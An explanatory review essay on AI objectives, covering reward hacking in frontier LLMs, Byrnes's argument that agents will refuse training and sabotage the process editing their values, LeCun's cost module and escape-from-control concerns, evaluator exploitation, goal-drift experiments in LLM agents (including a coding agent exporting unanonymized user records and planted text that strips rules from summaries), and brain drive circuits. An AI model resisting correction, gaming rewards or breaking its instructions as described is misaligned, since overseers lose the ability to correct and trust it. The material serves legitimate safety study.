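Newer tests give mixed results. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and deliberately misbehave to score well, whereas older systems found such tricks by accident. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to the next. When they trained models on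 examples instead, the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily. If that is right, two models could learn from the same rewards and still differ considerably in how inclined they are to cheat.

### An objective the agent cannot consult

The agents in the rocks-and-diamonds grid could apply their reward function to any future they imagined. Byrnes's agent learns about its reward function only from the rewards it receives, so it can only predict how much reward an imagined future would bring. Byrnes compares this to a person who expects not to enjoy a film the second time and then likes it even more.

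This changes what current-reward optimization protects. An agent that can consult its reward function adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), the score its present function gives to the state at each future step. An agent that has to predict its rewards can only use

Σ R̂ₖ(Sₜ), summed over the same steps

where R̂ₖ is its learned estimate at step k. The two sums match only where the estimate is accurate. Plans that nobody has tried before are where it is least likely to be accurate, and a clever planner will come up with many of them.

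To see the consequences, imagine a planner that has the CoinRun critic's values and can foresee the effects of its own training. It gives 10 to reaching the end wall and 0 to the coin. The designers offer it extra training that would make it seek coins wherever they are. In a level where the coin lies off the route to the wall, the choice looks like this:

| Choice | What the agent then does | Score by its learned estimate | Score by the actual reward function |
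|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the training | Runs to the wall | 10 | 0 |
| Accept the training | Gets the coin | 0 | 10 |

The agent refuses the change because it has only its learned estimate to judge by, though it would accept if it could consult its reward function. An agent that anticipates changes to its objective is still guaranteed, in a sense, to try to preserve it, but the objective it preserves is now the learned estimate. The reward function threatens that estimate because it drives the updates. In the grid, the designer worried that the agent would protect a bad reward function from the user, whereas here the agent protects bad values from a good reward function.

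A change-ignoring agent would still have no motive to resist the training, so that part of Everitt and colleagues' analysis applies here too. But its indifference doesn't ensure that training corrects the estimate before the agent carries out an irreversible plan. The reward function scores the result only afterwards, and if the plan was to disable the training process, the reward function may never be applied.

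Byrnes expects that an agent with foresight will, by default, sabotage the process that edits its desires. He considers protecting this process with computer security one of the less promising remedies, and would rather have the agent come to like and endorse being edited. He also points out that learned desires may not be consistent. The agent may find a plan attractive when it thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way. Such an agent has no single function to preserve, so the theorems about preserving one apply only loosely.

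### Too much updating and too little

Learned values can miss what the reward function was meant to teach, but in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that fixing this with more training creates the opposite danger. More training fits the agent's desires ever more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the agent may learn that it can get better feedback by kidnapping people's families.

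Byrnes explores whether it would help to stop updating the agent's desires at some point while letting it keep learning facts. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches a person a fact without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and loving it gives them a new desire. An AI that stopped learning facts would be useless, but one that stopped acquiring desires might still be very capable, especially if it relied more on planning than on habit.

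The can-collecting robot shows the trade-off in freezing values early. If its values freeze before it first backs into a recycling box, it will never learn to tip boxes over, but it will also keep any quirks it has already picked up. For example, if it has found cans only in the kitchen, it may have come to value kitchens, and no later experience will correct this.

In Byrnes's terms, goal misgeneralization comes from desires that don't get updated, and gaming comes from updates that make things worse. More updating helps if the learner is wrong and the reward function is right, but hurts if the reward function is wrong. In CoinRun, an example of the first case, a few levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference. A designer who could reliably tell whether the learner or the reward function was wrong would have little need for the compromise, because finding the errors in a reward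 function is most of the work of fixing it.

Early stopping works in ordinary machine learning because a model tends to learn the general pattern in its data before it memorizes the noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent would likewise learn the intended goal before the loopholes. He compares the goal "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the agent to think about what another person believes, so the honest goal is not obviously simpler. He expects the agent to learn the dishonest goal first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them, and this would leave no good moment to stop training.

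Byrnes thinks switching off all updates after a set time is too crude, so he looks at ways to block only some of them. A designer might let desires keep changing but keep all the others weaker than one chosen desire. On his account, the brain also blocks updates selectively, since its compassion detector stops learning when nobody is present.

Freezing values early also makes an agent harder to predict. If an agent fully maximizes its reward function, people can study the function and work out at least some of the strategies it would favour. Values that froze partway through training depend on the order of the agent's experiences, the biases of its learning algorithm and perhaps even the random numbers used to start training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with the shifting meaning of the concepts that desires refer to, and he offers no solution to the dilemma.

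### Avoiding the first cigarette

The agent may also decide for itself which updates to block. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he tried smoking, he might well find it rewarding, and the reward would make him want to smoke again. He calls this strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration." An AI could do the same if it understood its own learning well enough to predict which experiences would change what it wants.

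An agent can use this strategy without changing its reward function. Even if the function were locked, accurate and perfectly aligned with the designer's wishes, the agent could still avoid situations in which rewards would change its desires in ways it didn't want. An AI might also have more direct options that people lack. It could adjust its own learning rates, build a successor that updates differently, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires and undo it.

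A designer would welcome this behaviour if the agent already had good values and was protecting them from a flawed reward function. Byrnes lists Turner among the writers who have explored this hope, in which an AI becomes reflective enough to manage changes in its own values. The same behaviour is alarming in an agent that learned the wrong goal early on and now avoids the experiences that would correct it. The two cases look the same to the agent, because in both it is protecting what it currently cares about. Which values it protects may depend on which it acquired first.

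The motive to preserve current values is strongest in agents that care about the distant future. Byrnes describes a man leading a long disarmament project because he desperately wants to prevent nuclear war. If somebody offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, he will refuse, because he wants the project to succeed and would stop working on it if he accepted.

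People don't resist every change to their desires. Byrnes would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Many people even welcome how their values change as they get older. So an intelligent agent could have plans for the future and still accept some kinds of correction. To get an AI to do so, its designers would have to make it value the process that edits its desires. Byrnes suspects that they would need tools for seeing what the AI was thinking to give rewards precise enough to teach this.

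## Designs that store the objective apart from the planner

The agents in the previous section learn about their reward function only through the rewards they receive. Other agents consult a separate objective every time they decide what to do. In one design, a fixed module scores the futures the agent predicts. In another, a language agent reads its goal from a piece of text.

### A hard-wired source of discomfort

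*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches an AI system inspired by the brain. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states each would lead to, and a cost module rates those states by how uncomfortable they would be for the agent. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

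The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds, breaking a hard-coded rule. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. A simple version that looks three steps ahead would add them up like this:

cost = IC(s₁) + IC(s₂) + IC(s₃) + critic(s₃)

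Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has a low battery, that each step of walking costs 1 in wasted energy, and that standing still costs nothing:

| Plan | Intrinsic cost of the three steps | Critic's estimate of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the charger | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot walks to the charger, even though the intrinsic cost over the three steps alone would be lower if it stood still. A learned estimate can therefore determine the agent's action even when the agent consults a fixed objective.

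LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable in order to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Neither the agent's learning nor anyone outside may alter it, so nobody can tamper with it or repair it. However, LeCun allows another part of the system, the configurator, to modulate the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. Whatever controls the configurator could therefore reduce the penalty for wielding dangerous tools without changing the module's code.

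The agent has little reason to replace its intrinsic cost module, because it evaluates future outcomes with the cost function it has now, as in current-reward optimization. Critics have focused on what the module would contain.

### What to put in the module

LeCun suggests that the agent might feel good when it stands up, has a full battery, meets something new, spends time with people or sees joy in people nearby. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent built this way would probably try to escape human control, and that nobody yet knows what to put in the module instead.

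Some of the suggested drives by themselves give an agent reasons to want control over its situation. An agent that dislikes a low battery may realize that people could refuse to recharge it. It could flatter them, or arrange to recharge itself without asking. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. Byrnes doesn't think deleting these drives would solve the problem, since an AI may need curiosity to work at all, and even wanting to design a better solar cell creates the same motive.

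The drives that are supposed to make the agent kind are harder to assess, because LeCun describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes guesses that engineers might have people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or is in pain. The engineers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. If the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until they are delirious enough to thank it repeatedly, the network may give the scene a perfect score, because the robot has company, the people praise it and seem joyful, and nobody is in pain.

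Byrnes accepts that the agent would not necessarily start buying heroin, just as he doesn't seek it out himself. But the network that scores kindness and the critic that predicts those scores would both have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training. The planner makes this worse by searching for whatever scores best. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys watching films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers that certain strange textures please it enormously because the frozen network mistakenly gives them high scores. Under LeCun's rule, nobody could then correct the network.

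One commenter objects that some of the problems might be less severe because the cost module would read the world model's internal description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agrees that they might be, but adds that people would then have to label descriptions they may not understand, and that the descriptions would keep changing as the world model learned.

Another commenter treats immutability as a matter of degree. Engineers will revise the module between versions of the AI, so in effect the module learns very slowly and under supervision. The commenter would slow down the world model as well, perhaps allowing no large changes within five years, so that people and safeguards could keep up. This rule is more practical than LeCun's, but a company that followed it would have an AI that learned much more slowly than its competitors'.

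### Plans that the evaluator overrates

Turner made a more general argument in 2022 against building an AI to seek high ratings for its plans. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to fool her, and he will get better at fooling her as he gets cleverer.

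Turner thinks the same is true of an AI that searches for the plan an evaluator rates highest, even if the AI cannot modify the evaluator. If the evaluator rates plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce, the AI will look for plans that seem to produce diamonds, including plans that produce none. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

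The problem grows as the planner searches more plans. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the evaluator will overrate its top-rated plan by about 1.5 if it rates 10 plans, 3.2 if it rates 1,000, and 4.9 if it rates a million.

A planner can still do well with an evaluator like this. If the plans' real values follow a bell curve as wide as the errors, half of the winning plan's lead is real on average, and a planner that searches more plans keeps finding better ones. More searching stops helping, and may do harm, when the evaluator's errors on a few plans, such as the heroin scheme, are far larger than the real differences between good plans. Turner's argument therefore depends on how common such plans are and how easily a planner can find them.

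Other researchers replied that the evaluator can make mistakes as long as its particular planner cannot exploit them. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan, or even the planner's whole training history. It could also reject any plan that would make the planner smarter without improving the evaluator to match.

They also doubted that Turner's alternative, an AI that simply wants diamonds, avoids the problem. Somebody has to train the AI to want them, and if the trainer mistakenly rewards it for holding a picture of diamonds up to its camera, it may learn to want pictures. An AI that wants actual diamonds might find a cheaper manufacturing process that adds impurities, and have to decide how impure a diamond can be. Turner replied that such an AI may stumble on errors in its own values but has no wish to find them, whereas an AI that wants high ratings looks for errors in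 its evaluator.

Byrnes, who joined the discussion later, distinguished choosing the plan that feels best, which almost everyone does, from setting out to produce that feeling, which only a hedonist does. Turner said they seemed to agree. But LeCun's planner could go wrong without being a hedonist. It looks for the plan that the module gives the lowest cost, so a thorough enough search will find the module's mistakes even if the agent has no interest in the module itself.

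A planner that compares only two or three plans would rarely run into a disastrous mistake, but one of Turner's critics notes that it would probably not be very capable.

### Measuring the effect of a harder search

Language models make it possible to measure how far a search can go before the evaluator's errors take over. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, and a fixed reward model picks the one it rates highest. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what this does to the quality of the chosen answer. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to do the picking. The true score followed a simple curve:

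R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the model would normally give, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and by d = α/β all the improvement is gone. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n sampling, the formula for the curve had log d in place of the last d.

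*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the picture. It finds that performance is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the search is allowed. The experiments used a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, as the standard of true quality, and trained reward models on top of models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

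According to this formula, searching harder helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the designer needs more data. Because of the logarithm, doubling the amount of useful search requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and raises performance by only about 41%. Under the formula performance levels off, whereas in the 2022 curve it falls, but the paper notes that either can happen.

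The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed during the search, so locking them would have made no difference. A permanent lock would have made the problem harder to fix, since the way to make more search worthwhile is to collect more comparisons and train a better reward model.

### Goals written in plain language

A language agent calls a language model repeatedly to plan, reason and choose actions, and its goal is ordinary text stored outside the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this design makes AI systems much easier to align. These agents act as though they have beliefs and desires and make plans based on them, so people can predict their behaviour the way they predict each other's.

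Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents help with misspecified rewards, goal misgeneralization and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems. A designer who wants an agent to get the coin in CoinRun can write "get the coin" in a file, without turning the goal into a formula or hoping that the agent infers it from rewards. Anyone can later open the file and read the goal, and further training of the model doesn't change the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence by about a factor of ten.

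Whether this design keeps an agent's values stable depends largely on the model that reads the file. If training has given that model values of its own, or someone has found a way to manipulate it, a clearly written goal may have little influence on what the agent does. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asks why the paper doesn't discuss the model's security. Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the base model in a related scheme, and the defences he proposed were demanding.

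### Drifting away from a written goal

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund to test how well agents keep to a written goal. They instructed each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and no stock served both goals. For 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to switch.

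The researchers measured drift as the share of its budget that an unpressured agent invested in line with the goal, minus the share that a pressured agent invested that way. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

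Even with these stronger instructions, agents had trouble returning to their main goal after pursuing another one. In a second experiment, the agent had to make profits until it met a target and then switch to minimizing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks even after 64 quarters, and tended only slightly to keep old ones in the hardest tests.

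The agents seem to have drifted because they were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, not just because their instructions were far back in the text. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with one long filler message, almost all the drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

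Newer models handle the emails better but can still drift after taking over from a model that drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift when they ran the 30-quarter test on models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its written goal over 30 quarters. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.

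In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 quarters, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. One of the main attractions of a written goal is that it is easy to edit, but the edit had no effect on these two models. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

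### The same words, read differently

A written goal can stay the same while the agent's interpretation of it changes, or turns out not to be what its author meant. Some of the trading agents said they were following their goal but kept stocks that didn't fit it. Menon and colleagues suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they didn't state that the money available to invest included the stocks the agent already held. When the researchers added this to the instructions, GPT-5 mini stopped drifting, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. Either the agents had been unsure what the goal required, or they had interpreted it in a way that suited preferences they already had.

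An agent's preferences can also override a clear instruction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, along with a written rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule was to save time by relying on a cached login instead of checking the user's credentials again before sensitive operations. Comments in the code, supposedly from colleagues or auditors, contained arguments for better security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, it rarely broke the rule.

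Many companies would be glad that GPT-5 mini ignored a rule that made their payment system less secure. The written objective stayed the same, and the agent's learned values may have served the company better. But the agent would react the same way to a false security warning, so anyone who can add comments to the code can get it to disobey legitimate instructions. Learned values can also make an agent behave worse. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when comments argued that the full data would be more useful, and it openly reported that it was exporting user records without anonymizing them.

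The text also has to reach the model. Agents that work for a long time periodically summarize their history to save space, and the summary may leave out standing instructions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 constraints that a team might agree on during a project, such as using one database because the client had vetoed another. 91% of the constraints remained after one round of summarizing, 62% after two, and 46% after three.

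Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents reliably followed rules they could see but broke them after a summary omitted them. The effect was 8.3 times as large for a company's own policies as for basic safety norms, which makes sense if models learn the safety norms in training, whereas a company's policies exist only in the text. An attacker can also plant text that causes the summary to omit a particular rule. Chen's strongest version of this attack worked on every model tested, including one that had resisted a simpler version but broke the rule 65% of the time under the stronger one.

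Chen addresses this by pinning the rules so that the summarizer cannot remove them. Pinning takes about 47 tokens (word fragments) and reduced violations to 0%, although Chen also reports cases where it fails. Separation works here as its supporters hope, because the agent was already disposed to follow the rule and broke it only because the summarizer had removed it.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, goes further by having ordinary code store the agent's plan and supply it whenever the agent acts. In a puzzle game, agents with this store never abandoned their plan, while agents without it did so at essentially every step. The difference is less impressive than it sounds because, when the store was off, the code still worked out a plan but hid it from the agent. The score therefore measured whether the agent happened to follow a plan it had never seen. The main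 result also comes from a single game. No agent completed a level in 52 runs, so the ones that stuck to their plans were no more successful than the others.

### An agent that chooses its own goals

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) takes the opposite approach and lets the agent generate its own objectives. People do this routinely. Gershman's examples include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, and children who, when asked to play, walk along a spiral of tape to reach a box of stickers instead of going straight to it. The agent chooses a goal by a fixed rule, which Gershman calls a subjective function. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and learns how to get there in the usual way.

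The rule he proposes is to pick goals that should bring the most pleasant surprise. Formally, the agent adds up the temporal-difference errors it expects while pursuing a goal, with later errors counting for less. Each error adds the agent's next estimate of value and subtracts its previous one, so almost everything cancels, leaving

U = V − V̂

Here V is the discounted reward the agent will actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. Suppose V is 0.8 for solving a maze and the agent's estimate is 0.3. Then U is 0.5, and the maze is an attractive goal. Once the agent has mastered the maze, its estimate is also 0.8, so U is 0 and the agent looks for another goal. Goals that are far too hard also score about 0, because the agent makes no progress on them.

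An agent that chooses its own rewards could cheat by deciding that everything is rewarding. Gershman notes that evolution would soon remove an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs, but an artificial agent needs some other protection. Under his rule, an agent that found everything rewarding would come to expect reward everywhere, so nothing would surprise it and U would fall to 0. It could try to stay surprised by learning more slowly, but it would then get worse at reaching its goals, which would lower V.

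This protection takes effect only once the agent's expectations have caught up. Until then, deciding to enjoy everything would count as an enormous pleasant surprise. The protection also weakens in a second version of the rule, which Gershman introduces because agents may still prefer valuable goals after they have nothing left to learn:

V − (1 − α)V̂

Setting α to 0 gives the original rule. When α is above 0, an agent whose estimates are perfectly accurate still scores αV, so permanent bliss has value again. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and that this may explain why some are more prone to self-deception than others.

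The rule can also encourage a subtler form of self-deception. If an agent's estimate is too optimistic, V̂ is higher than V and U is negative, so the agent tends to avoid information that would correct the estimate. Gershman thinks this supports the theory as an account of human behaviour, because people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. An AI built on the same rule might avoid finding out that one of its goals was less rewarding than it thought. Gershman has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

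## How the brain computes hunger, thirst and other drives

Animals have something like LeCun's fixed cost module. A thirsty rat can learn where to find water, but learning doesn't remove its need for water. Much of the circuitry for hunger, thirst and similar drives is in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and in the brainstem below it. Most learning and planning takes place elsewhere, mainly in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and the structures that work with it. This architectural separation is only partial, because signals pass in both directions and some of those that reach the hypothalamus depend on what the animal has learned.

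### Neurons for thirst and hunger

A barrier keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. Two small structures in the forebrain lack this barrier, so they can sense the body's water balance directly. A Stanford team studied thirst neurons that make an animal feel bad when it has drunk too little. According to Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, their work supports drive reduction, a theory from the 1940s that animals learn whatever behaviour relieves a bodily need.

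The best-studied hunger cells are the AgRP neurons, a small population in the hypothalamus. They become more active the longer an animal goes without food, partly because of changes in hormones such as leptin and ghrelin. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes experiments in which researchers switched these neurons on in well-fed mice. The mice began to eat within minutes and ate about as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Silencing the neurons makes animals stop eating, even to the point of starvation.

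However, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* points out that these neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet throughout the meal. The paper attributes the continued eating to a chemical signal from the neurons that lasts long after they stop firing.

Researchers disagree about whether AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, work by making hunger unpleasant or by making food more rewarding. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided activation of these neurons, which suggests that they eat to get relief. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated the neurons shortly before giving mice a particular food. The mice came to prefer that food, and a single trial was enough to make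 them overeat it later. Both findings could be right, because activating the neurons may be unpleasant when there is no food and rewarding when there is, as the review *Obesity* suggests. The difference would matter to an engineer copying the mechanism, because an agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to prevent it, while one that only enjoys food more when hungry has a reason to make itself hungry.

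Hunger also changes what the brain learns from. Some midbrain neurons release bursts of dopamine that resemble the temporal-difference error in an actor-critic agent. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that AgRP neurons increase the dopamine response to food and suppress the response to other rewards. The AgRP neurons reduce the inhibition of the dopamine neurons, which then respond more strongly when food appears, but AgRP activity doesn't trigger dopamine release by itself.

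Eating requires little of the brain. *The Mesencephalic Trigeminal Nucleus Controls Food Intake and Body Weight* describes experiments on rats whose lower brainstem had been surgically disconnected from everything above it. When researchers put food in their mouths, the rats still licked, chewed and swallowed, and they adjusted these movements in response to fullness signals from the gut. So the brainstem can regulate a meal without the cortex, or even the hypothalamus, at least when the animal doesn't have to find the food itself.

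### A sudden taste for salt

Wild animals often run short of sodium, but laboratory rats almost never do, so sodium is useful for testing whether an animal has to learn the value of something it needs. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. Each time, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and soon learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing.

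After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Some of the attraction to the salt lever may have depended on earlier practice at approaching the sugar lever, but this can't explain why the rats ignored the third one.

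The standard learning rule does not easily explain this result. A critic trained this way would have given the salt lever a low value and raised it only after the lever had led to something good. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats had learned what the lever predicted, and that when they saw it again, their brains used the body's current state to work out how attractive that outcome was. Byrnes's agent cannot use its reward function to score an outcome it merely expects, but the rats seem to have done something close to that, at least for salt.

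The result also shows that an objective can stay stable while desires change. The rats needed the same sodium balance throughout, but a night without enough sodium reversed what they wanted. After they recovered, their attraction to the lever partly reverted to avoidance, although they had not tasted the strong solution again. An animal with fixed desires would avoid salt even when it needed it.

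Animals can also follow such a learned prediction when it is false. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which rats drank a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they sought out the bitter or sour liquid, although it no longer contained salt.

### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine drives and learning in a single mathematical model. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point h\*. The drive D measures how far the body's current state H is from all its set points together:

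D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), summed over the variables i

The exponents n and m determine how quickly the drive grows. If an action changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With one variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is simply the square of the gap between the variable and its set point. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of energy and eats three meals of 3 units each:

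| Meal | Gap before | Drive before | Gap after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 short | 36 | 3 short | 9 | 27 |
| Second | 3 short | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 3 over | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth 27, 9 or −9 depending on the state of the body, even though the rule for computing reward stays the same. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) note in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* that researchers commonly use n = 4 and m = 3, which would give rewards of about 6.6, 4.3 and −4.3.

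One unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal in the example is also 6 units short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, before the first meal and √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or about 37.1, afterwards. The reward for the meal is therefore about 13.8 instead of 27. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that real needs interfere with each other in this way. Hunger, for instance, inhibits sexual behaviour.

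An animal in this model can't profit by starving itself in order to enjoy its next meal. Going from the set point to a gap of 6 costs 36, and the two meals that close the gap earn 27 + 9 = 36. The cost also comes first, so an animal that discounts later rewards ends up worse off. The general result follows from adding up the rewards over time, where Dₜ is the drive at step t and γ is the discount:

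Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁, summed from t = 0

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so when γ is below 1, the animal can increase its total reward only by keeping future drives low. Keramati and Gutkin prove a continuous-time version of this and conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective. Without discounting, the animal's total reward would depend only on its starting and final drives, so passing through a dangerous famine on the way would not reduce it.

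### Taste as an estimate of nutrition

Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain computes reward from an estimate of what the food will do, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

K̂ is the estimated effect, but the body's state changes by the real effect, K. If 3 units of food go straight into the example animal's stomach, its drive falls from 36 to 9, but it tastes nothing, so K̂ is 0 and it gets no reward. A calorie-free sweetener gives a reward but leaves the drive unchanged. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if the estimate is right on average.

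An older experiment supports this distinction between reward and relief. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, then pecked it less as their thirst faded. The second group never switched, although the yellow key would have relieved their thirst just as well. In a related test, the animals stopped after receiving the same total amount of water, regardless of how much bypassed the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals reproduce both results. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* reproduces a similar result with a version of the model for salt, whose simulated animals approach weak salt solutions and avoid strong ones.

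The model also explains why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal each time. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal then came without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learns to do the same, because warming up early keeps its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours. The original drive reduction theory could not explain this, since the animals had no need to relieve when the signal came.

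### Tests on salt, dopamine and simulated bodies

Reproducing known results is a fairly weak test, especially for a model with several adjustable parameters. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They fitted the model to the choices of sodium-deprived rats, then checked it against dopamine recordings they had not used for fitting. Such rats drink table salt and lithium chloride about equally, because the two taste alike to them, but avoid potassium chloride. The dopamine recordings and the model's prediction errors showed the same pattern, with strong responses to table salt and lithium chloride but not to potassium chloride. Both fell as the rats received more salt.

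Duriez and colleagues scaled the model and the recordings to match on the first five infusions of salt, so their comparison of the two tested only how far the response fell over the next five. The recordings came from five rats, and with so few animals, finding no significant difference between model and data is weak evidence that the model is right.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also raises doubts about dopamine's role. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the dopamine signal, didn't change the animals' appetite for salt. However, dopamine neurons responded to salt differently when the body lacked sodium. Dopamine might therefore reflect the need for salt, and perhaps help animals learn about it, without having to act in the nucleus accumbens for them to want salt.

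In simulations, behaviour can differ even when the reward function is the same. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained simulated four-legged animals to gather red and blue food, each supplying a different nutrient. They rewarded the animals for bringing their levels of both nutrients closer to their set points, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. Some animals' bodies could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other, while others discarded any surplus of one of them. Although their reward functions were identical, animals with different bodies developed different long-term diets, which matched patterns biologists have found in real animals on unbalanced food.

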